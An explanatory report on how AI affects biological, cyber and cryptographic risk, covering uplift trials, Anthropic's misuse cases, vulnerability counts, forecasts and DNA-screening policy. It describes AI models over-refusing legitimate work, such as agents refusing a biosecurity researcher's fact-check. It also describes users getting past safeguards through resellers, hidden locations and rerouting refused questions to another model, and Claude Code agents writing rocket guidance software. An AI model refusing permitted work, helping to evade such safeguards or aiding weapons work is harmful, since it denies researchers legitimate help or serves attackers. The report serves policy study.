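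Safeguards can also block legitimate researchers. When Turner, a biosecurity researcher, asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the job by hand. Safeguards that block such work reduce how much AI helps beneficial research as well as harmful research.

These trials can't measure the most important outcome, which is whether an attack plan would work. Letting participants carry one out would be unethical, so graders have to estimate, and nobody can test how often they are right. Gupta and colleagues consider this an unavoidable limit of such research. For the same reason, nobody can safely check whether an expert with AI could produce a new kind of weapon. Trials with paid volunteers also don't show how a person with real intent would behave, how long they would persist or whether the police would notice them.

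Other gaps exist only because trials are slow and expensive. Researchers could give experienced biologists a harmless laboratory project with and without AI, which none of the trials described here did. They could also repeat Active Site's trial with current models and enough people to detect a doubling. A repeat with 300 people in each group and the same schedule would take more than 90,000 hours of laboratory time, and the models would probably be out of date before the results appeared.

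## Documented misuse and dual-use discoveries

Outside trials, AI companies can see in their own records how some people use their models for risky research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern biological research that could have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

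### Five cases in biology

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. All of them bypassed the controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude, some through resellers and some by hiding their location.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Model | Effect of the safeguards |
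|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | Writing a grant application | Unnamed | Blocked the request |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | A complete draft grant application | Opus 5 | None |
| Venom toxins, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Building a database and design software | Unnamed | Almost none |
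| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Computational design, progress reports | Unnamed | Almost none |

None of the five involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models.

The safeguards stopped much less of this work than headlines such as CNN's suggest (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic eventually banned the accounts in the two toxin cases, but for breaking its rules on location. It had designed its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, and the toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds, mostly with medical aims.

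The amount of help also varied a lot. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judges that the benefit was mainly clerical. Opus 5 drafted the whole smallpox-family application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013) found that Australian health researchers spent an average of 38 working days on a new proposal. An hour's draft is probably not as good as 38 days' work, but it still saves a lot of planning and writing time. The experiments would take as long as before and would need a high-containment laboratory, which the applicants said they had.

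### Why a grant application raised concern

The chikungunya grant application worried Anthropic because it proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The aim was a virus that spreads more easily and evades the immune system better. Such research can help with vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told *The New York Times* that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

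The filter blocked every exchange about the application, but the research continued. When Anthropic investigated, it found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit written results from the same chikungunya project.

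Outside experts disagree about how to read the five cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, described the users to *The New York Times* as state-sponsored developers of biological weapons, which goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious in an interview with Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). He pointed out that the viruses and other disease agents in the cases are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To tell whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's ties and funding, and whether the country has such a programme.

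The users' efforts to hide are ambiguous too. Secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but a scientist in a country Anthropic doesn't serve may only want the tools that colleagues abroad have. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports, which might have been concealment or ordinary confidentiality. Even a full account of a user's motives might not show whether the work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists employed by the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

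Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better, mainly because Anthropic removed the details that could support a stronger one. The company also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic said most were ordinary civilian science, without giving the number that weren't.

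Intent is much clearer in some of the report's conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. This is the report's most direct evidence that agents can do the work of extra staff in a weapons programme. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

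### The drug-discovery exercise of 2022

The idea that one tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is older than today's AI agents. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed possible drug molecules and scored them with AI models. One model predicted toxicity, which normally lowered a molecule's score. Before a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead.

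*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes software that the researchers had built to find medicines. With hardly any changes, the software within hours proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and others appeared to be new.

The researchers never made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted, or stable, or even possible to produce. AI-generated designs can fail. Most of OpenAI's protein designs, for example, did not bind to their targets. The chemist Derek Lowe also objected in his 2022 column *Deliberately Optimizing for Harm* that someone who wants to kill people doesn't need a new compound, because the existing ones are deadly enough.

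In response to their result, Urbina and colleagues called for controlled access to such models, ethics training for science students and a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. The exercise has since become a standard example in debates about AI and weapons. It is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for harmful molecules as much as the search for helpful ones, because both searches used the same software and computers. The later stages are less alike, because only a medicine has to be shown to be safe in years of trials.

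### Counting flaws in software

Nobody can count how many dangerous ideas AI has produced in biology, but computer security has a shared public list, called CVE, in which most publicly known vulnerabilities get a number. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they shouldn't, such as read another person's files. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them and attackers look for them to use them, and both search in much the same way.

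The yearly number of new entries on that list has more than doubled. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

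Some of the growth has causes other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing old backlogs, the growing amount of software, and open-source projects that are only now getting sustained attention. More organisations can also issue CVE numbers than before, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. No source separates these causes precisely, so the doubling is an upper limit on AI's contribution to the yearly total only if the other causes didn't shrink.

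The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total. Applied to CVE.ICU's counts, 1.4% gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,370 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found an increase of almost 100% in the number of exploitations.

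Zero Day Clock deliberately avoids calculating the percentage of published flaws that are exploited. Catalogues of exploited flaws record when somebody listed a flaw, which may be years after its discovery. More organisations can also now issue identifying numbers for flaws, which inflates the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to danger than the percentage, but it doesn't measure damage, because one flaw might let criminals into a single small company and another into thousands of hospitals.

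The doubling also does not show that AI helped the attackers. In July 2026 a VulnCheck researcher thought that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them, and put the share of AI-discovered flaws that had been exploited at about 1% (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But attackers have used AI in individual cases. In May Google reported the first publicly documented case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a flaw that nobody had yet fixed, and said it may have stopped them before they could use it widely (HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*).

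Attackers can also do a great deal without a new flaw, and counting flaws misses the capacity that AI agents add to such attacks. Many of the break-ins that Anthropic describes began with stolen passwords or deceptive emails, which the CVE list does not cover. A Russian espionage operation had AI agents automatically rebuild its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. In another case, a suspected member of a criminal group collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

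### Fixes that lag behind discoveries

Searching for software flaws helps defenders only when someone fixes the flaws found. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software and keeps a public ledger of them.

By 2 November, the total stood at 37,966 possible flaws, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, explains that 5,276 remained after excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. The ledger marked 217 of these, about 4%, as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the other 193. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026),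 the total had grown by almost 12,000 in two months, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

The ledger understates Glasswing's usefulness. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that large companies in the project, such as Microsoft and Cisco, can find and repair flaws in their own products without any entry appearing in the ledger. VulnCheck, which sells security data and is openly critical of the project, has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Attackers had exploited two of the 442, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%, but many of these flaws are only months old.

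Validation is again the limit. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still pending. Anthropic puts its share of correct findings at 94.2%. One project is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

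A slow queue is worse for defenders than for attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can test it directly. A maintainer has to sort real reports from false ones, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and wait for users to install it. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If so, attackers with similar models could find them too.

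### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and software updates depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard. A mathematician who found a fast method would have made an important discovery, and could also use it to read other people's encrypted data.

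On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods in use online. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

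The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The government referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged a faster move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

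This is very different from publishing a proof and inviting mathematicians to check it. Outsiders can't tell whether the methods only weaken some assumptions or break an algorithm completely.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a messy and confusing disclosure whose lack of detail led to a week of increasingly dire rumours online. Anthropic had also recently published separate work on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which made it harder for the public to tell the findings apart. Those weaknesses are not serious enough to stop anyone using the algorithms.

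The companies defend this research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that other laboratories will look for them anyway. The second argument is plausible, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other. But defenders need a long time, because replacing an algorithm means updating millions of machines around the world, including phones, bank and government systems, and old equipment. An agent can find and test a mathematical shortcut with only a computer. New encryption also can't protect messages intercepted and stored before the change. Extra research capacity may therefore produce risk faster in cryptography than in any other field.

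### Misuse that nobody reports

Companies can report only the misuse they notice. Anthropic's cases cover only its own models, and people who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any company. One of the weapons developers in the September report, a Chinese researcher working on software for electronic warfare, ran a local model alongside Claude. Careful users are harder to catch, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who hid their work badly.

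A rise in reported cases could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection, or both. If a company detects 5% of 200 dangerous projects, it finds 10. If it detects 10% the next year and nothing else changes, it finds 20, and misuse appears to have doubled. Anthropic doesn't know its own detection rate. It also chose the cases it reported because they were notable and new, so they aren't a representative sample of what its users do.

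Anthropic chooses what to publish. Gounder notes that no American law required the company to build the filter that caught the chikungunya application or to tell anyone about it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions, including that companies should offer their best biology models only to approved users. But it also disclosed that most of the toxin work got through and that a banned operator returned within days, which a company interested only in its image would have left out.

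Nobody has measured how much harm the bans prevented. That would require knowing what the scientists would have done without Claude and whether their projects would ever have hurt anyone. The competitor's model that received the questions Claude refused, which Anthropic has not named, might have answered all of them or none.

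## Whether risk must rise with research capacity

The only figures for the chance that an attack will happen and succeed come from asking people to estimate it. Trials and misuse reports don't measure that chance.

### What forecasters expect

The most widely quoted estimates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%.

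The institute then described 13 things AI might be able to do and asked how each would change the estimate. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% becomes about 3%, and an annual risk of 1.5% becomes about 14%.

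Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this well on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. After August 2025, when o3 was already in use, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people about the same year. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, which does not support the conclusion that the experts' estimate for the real world is now 1.5%. The two groups were made up of different people, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result suggests that people react more strongly to an imagined ability than to a real test score. Someone who hears that AI has outscored the best virologists may picture a system that is far better at everything else.

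Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so AI that helped only attackers would affect just part of the total risk.

The same 77 people predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median risk estimate fell to 0.2%.

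These forecasters expected risk to rise with ability, but less than proportionally. If a future trial found that half of the novices with AI succeeded, ten times the share in 2025, their median risk estimate would be 1.3%, about four times the original 0.3%. But their median forecast for the success rate in a repeat of the trial was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

A third survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, compared slow with rapid AI progress more directly. AI experts answered its questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe of any kind, not just biological, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The relative gap was much smaller for cybercrime. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion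 in 2031 with slow progress, and to $70 billion, about 50% more, with rapid progress.

Optimists and pessimists in that survey agreed that faster progress raises risk partly because it gives policy and society less time to adapt.

### When research speeds up and institutions do not

MacAskill and Moorhouse develop this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* under the name "asymmetric acceleration". AI can speed up research without speeding up human thought, elections or court cases. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. They compare the uneven speed-up to living through a century of inventions while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

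Their example from recent history is less dramatic. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring regulators to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that an explosion of new technology would significantly increase the annual risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Part of this increase comes from the faster pace alone. If a century of inventions carries a certain total risk, fitting them into a decade makes the annual risk ten times as high but leaves the total unchanged. Asymmetric acceleration can also raise the total risk.

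Suppose that, at today's pace, a new weapon will become possible in 50 years. Researchers will design a defence against it in 45 years, and governments will then need ten years to approve, build and distribute it, so people will be exposed for five years. If research and governments both become ten times as fast, the exposure shrinks to six months. If only research speeds up, the weapon becomes possible after five years but the defence isn't ready until after 14.5 years, so the exposure grows to nine and a half years.

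Wider access adds to the danger. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report, that abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new people through AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense similarly warns in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that AI shortens work that used to take years of expertise and expensive facilities. The trials support these claims much better for planning and design than for laboratory work.

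Even a purely defensive invention can make the world more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a country close to building an effective missile shield. Its rivals might attack before the shield is ready, because afterwards they could no longer deter that country.

### The steps in an attack and in a defence

The main argument against a matching rise in risk is that attackers also have slow work to do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that information harms nobody until someone physically makes and releases something. It also found that language models added little to what people could learn from the internet. Newer models have made that finding out of date, but attackers still have to do the physical work.

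In the invented example, suppose the weapon's 50 years consist of 40 years of research and ten of physical work. If research becomes ten times as fast and physical work doesn't change, the weapon is ready in year 14 and the defence in year 14.5, so the exposure is again six months. Faster research therefore lengthens the exposure only if the defender has more slow work left than the attacker.

For a biological attack, the steps on each side look roughly like this:

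| Side | Step | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Planning and design | Large gains on written tasks |
| Attacker | Getting materials | No good measurement |
| Attacker | Laboratory work | No significant gain for novices in 2025 |
| Attacker | Release without being caught | No good measurement |
| Defender | Noticing an outbreak | Some help with earlier warning |
| Defender | Designing a vaccine or drug | Large gains in proposing candidates |
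| Defender | Testing it on people | Little |
| Defender | Making and distributing it | Little |

AI helps both attackers and defenders most with thinking and least with physical work, but defenders have far more physical work to do. Unlike an attacker, a defender making a vaccine has to prove that it is safe and deliver it to billions of people. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so a faster designer could have saved only days. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and most of the world's population had to wait longer for a dose of any vaccine.

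AI can also help defenders notice an outbreak sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes sewage-testing networks that use computation to find new pathogens faster, and a model, EVEscape, that predicts which mutations may let a virus escape immunity before they become common. These tools work badly where nobody collects samples, and they can raise false alarms, so laboratories must still confirm the results.

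Defenders can do much of their slow work before an attack. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) proposes a national network of factories that could switch from ordinary research to emergency production within days, which would make fast design much more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light can disinfect indoor air. Neither depends on knowing which pathogen is coming. In the invented example, a defence built in advance would leave no period of exposure. Money and political will limit this kind of preparation more than research capacity does.

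Another argument for optimism, made in *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, is that AI assistants could do more for safety than for harm because far more people work on preventing biological attacks than on committing them. Defenders do outnumber attackers, but AI wouldn't increase their share of the work if it helped both sides equally. If 10,000 defenders and ten attackers all become three times as productive, defenders still do 1,000 times as much work as attackers, just as before. Defenders also have to turn their extra work into vaccines and equipment that reach people, whereas one successful attacker can cause an epidemic.

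*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND study, is more pessimistic. RAND found that biology currently favours the attacker, and that the defender's one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and knowledge. That advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defensive tools can also help attackers, so it is hard to predict which side a new tool will favour.

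Some evidence suggests that forecasters expect defenders to catch up eventually. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-range forecasts into yearly risks of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk from engineered pathogens would nearly double between the 2020s and 2030–2050, then fall. Superforecasters also expected a rise and then a fall. But both groups made their forecasts before today's agents existed, and forecasts of risks decades ahead are likely to involve guesswork.

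In software, unlike in biology, neither attackers nor defenders have much physical work to do, which removes a barrier for attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in seemingly helpful repairs. Defending against such an attack costs about a thousand times as much as carrying it out, and automated defences catch only about 62% of cases. But a software repair can reach millions of machines overnight, which no vaccine can do. If AI could also check and write repairs reliably, it would shorten almost every step of the defence. The backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

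### Limits on what AI models will do

Safeguards aim to make attacks harder without taking the same abilities away from honest researchers. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey judged that safeguards could work very well. Their median risk estimate rose to 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. With strong safeguards in place, it fell to 0.4%, which would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

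The 0.4% estimate assumed that AI companies would prevent people from tricking models into giving dangerous answers, that major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and that the law would require leading models to be closed, meaning that they run only on their developers' computers. Leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without supervision. The estimate therefore applies to a world with much stricter rules than the real one. Because it combines the measures, it also doesn't show how much any single one contributes.

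**Restricted release** keeps the riskiest abilities for approved users. Owens reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 targets, but that Anthropic does not offer protein design to the general public in its most capable model. Restriction reduces the number of people who can use the best tools, but nobody has measured how many attacks it prevents. It also gives whoever grants access a lot of power over science. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without distinguishing weapons programmes from hospitals.

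A gentler option is to send risky requests to a weaker model, so that an honest scientist gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards of this kind. The best public evidence that this can work is the bird flu case in Anthropic's misuse report, where the researcher got mainly clerical help. But models improve quickly, so a company has to keep checking that its weaker model is still weak enough.

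Any filter of this sort will mostly affect honest people, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will stop about 10,000 honest requests, or more than 1,000 for each dangerous one. To review the flagged requests, the company needs staff who know enough biology to judge them. If it refuses the requests automatically instead, it will hinder scientists who study dangerous diseases, including those trying to stop the diseases.

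Removing hazardous training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in a model after its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain between the two. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Biology might turn out differently if the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but this result is not evidence either way.

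Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. After that, it could not ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Anyone with the skill and computing power can also train an open-weight model further, and might restore some of what the developer left out.

The same problem affects specialised tools for designing molecules. In December 2025 the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design program, as open-source software. It is about ten times as fast as its predecessor, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit. The scan's experts saw steady refinement in this period rather than a fundamental change. Open release has large benefits, since a laboratory with little money can use, inspect and improve the same program as a drug company.

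RAND has suggested restricting only the biological data with the greatest potential for misuse. Steph Guerra, lead author on its August 2026 report, told Owens that most data could stay open and only legitimate scientists would get the restricted sets. She thinks it is good that biology has been open by default. Restrictions could slow research even for people who qualify, because they would have to apply and wait, and a student with an unusual idea may not bother.

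Google DeepMind has tried to leave design tools open while making their products easier to trace. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. DNA manufacturers could check orders for the mark. So far this is a proof of concept, and it can't identify designs from tools whose developers don't use it.

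### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders targets a physical step, so it can work whichever AI model a person used. Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed how someone could misuse the service. By the mid-2000s, private groups had responded by developing software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

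Edward You, who worked for the FBI on the American government's 2010 screening guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that screening had to establish what people were ordering and why. The experts could list dangerous sequences but knew much less about how to judge a customer's intentions. In hindsight, he would have invited people who understood logistics and the relationship between customers and suppliers.

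On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its earlier framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with approved software and keep records for at least eight years.
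- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening by trying to get past it.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

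The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. Two bills in Congress could close the gap. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, called for a law on screening. AI companies have an interest in such a law because screening puts the burden of prevention on another industry, but several DNA makers, which would bear that burden, want the law too.

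Biologists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but finds some of its terms too loose and expects a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States, leave out machines already in use, and cover only one of the ways to make a dangerous pathogen.

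Other countries may follow for commercial reasons. Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that foreign suppliers will adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, set targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would catch it. That would seriously hinder a careless buyer, but a patient one might look for the other 28%. The targets therefore include keeping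 it unclear which suppliers have weak screening.

AI could also make lists of known dangerous sequences less useful. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, warns that a fixed list won't be enough once it is relatively easy to design new organisms. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, a research problem that AI might also help solve.

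### Rules for risky research

Screening does not prevent dangerous work that a laboratory does openly with approved materials. A separate American policy, issued in July 2026, covers federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, said the policy rests on three principles: some research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, is too risky to do at all; everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks; and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting them.

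Such rules can reduce the risk of accidents, which the forecasters' estimates include, and can prevent scientists from creating and publishing dangerous knowledge. They are much less likely to stop someone working in secret or a laboratory funded by another government.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support. A virologist who can't tell whether a vaccine study counts as gain-of-function may drop it, and an institution that could lose its funding may tell its staff to avoid the whole subject. The rules would then reduce research on defences as well as threats.

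Preparing for outbreaks doesn't require telling honest scientists from dangerous ones. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. RAND also counts such preparation as deterrence, since an attack that doctors can quickly contain is less attractive. This may deter a government with clear aims, but probably works less well on a lone attacker who doesn't care about the odds of success.
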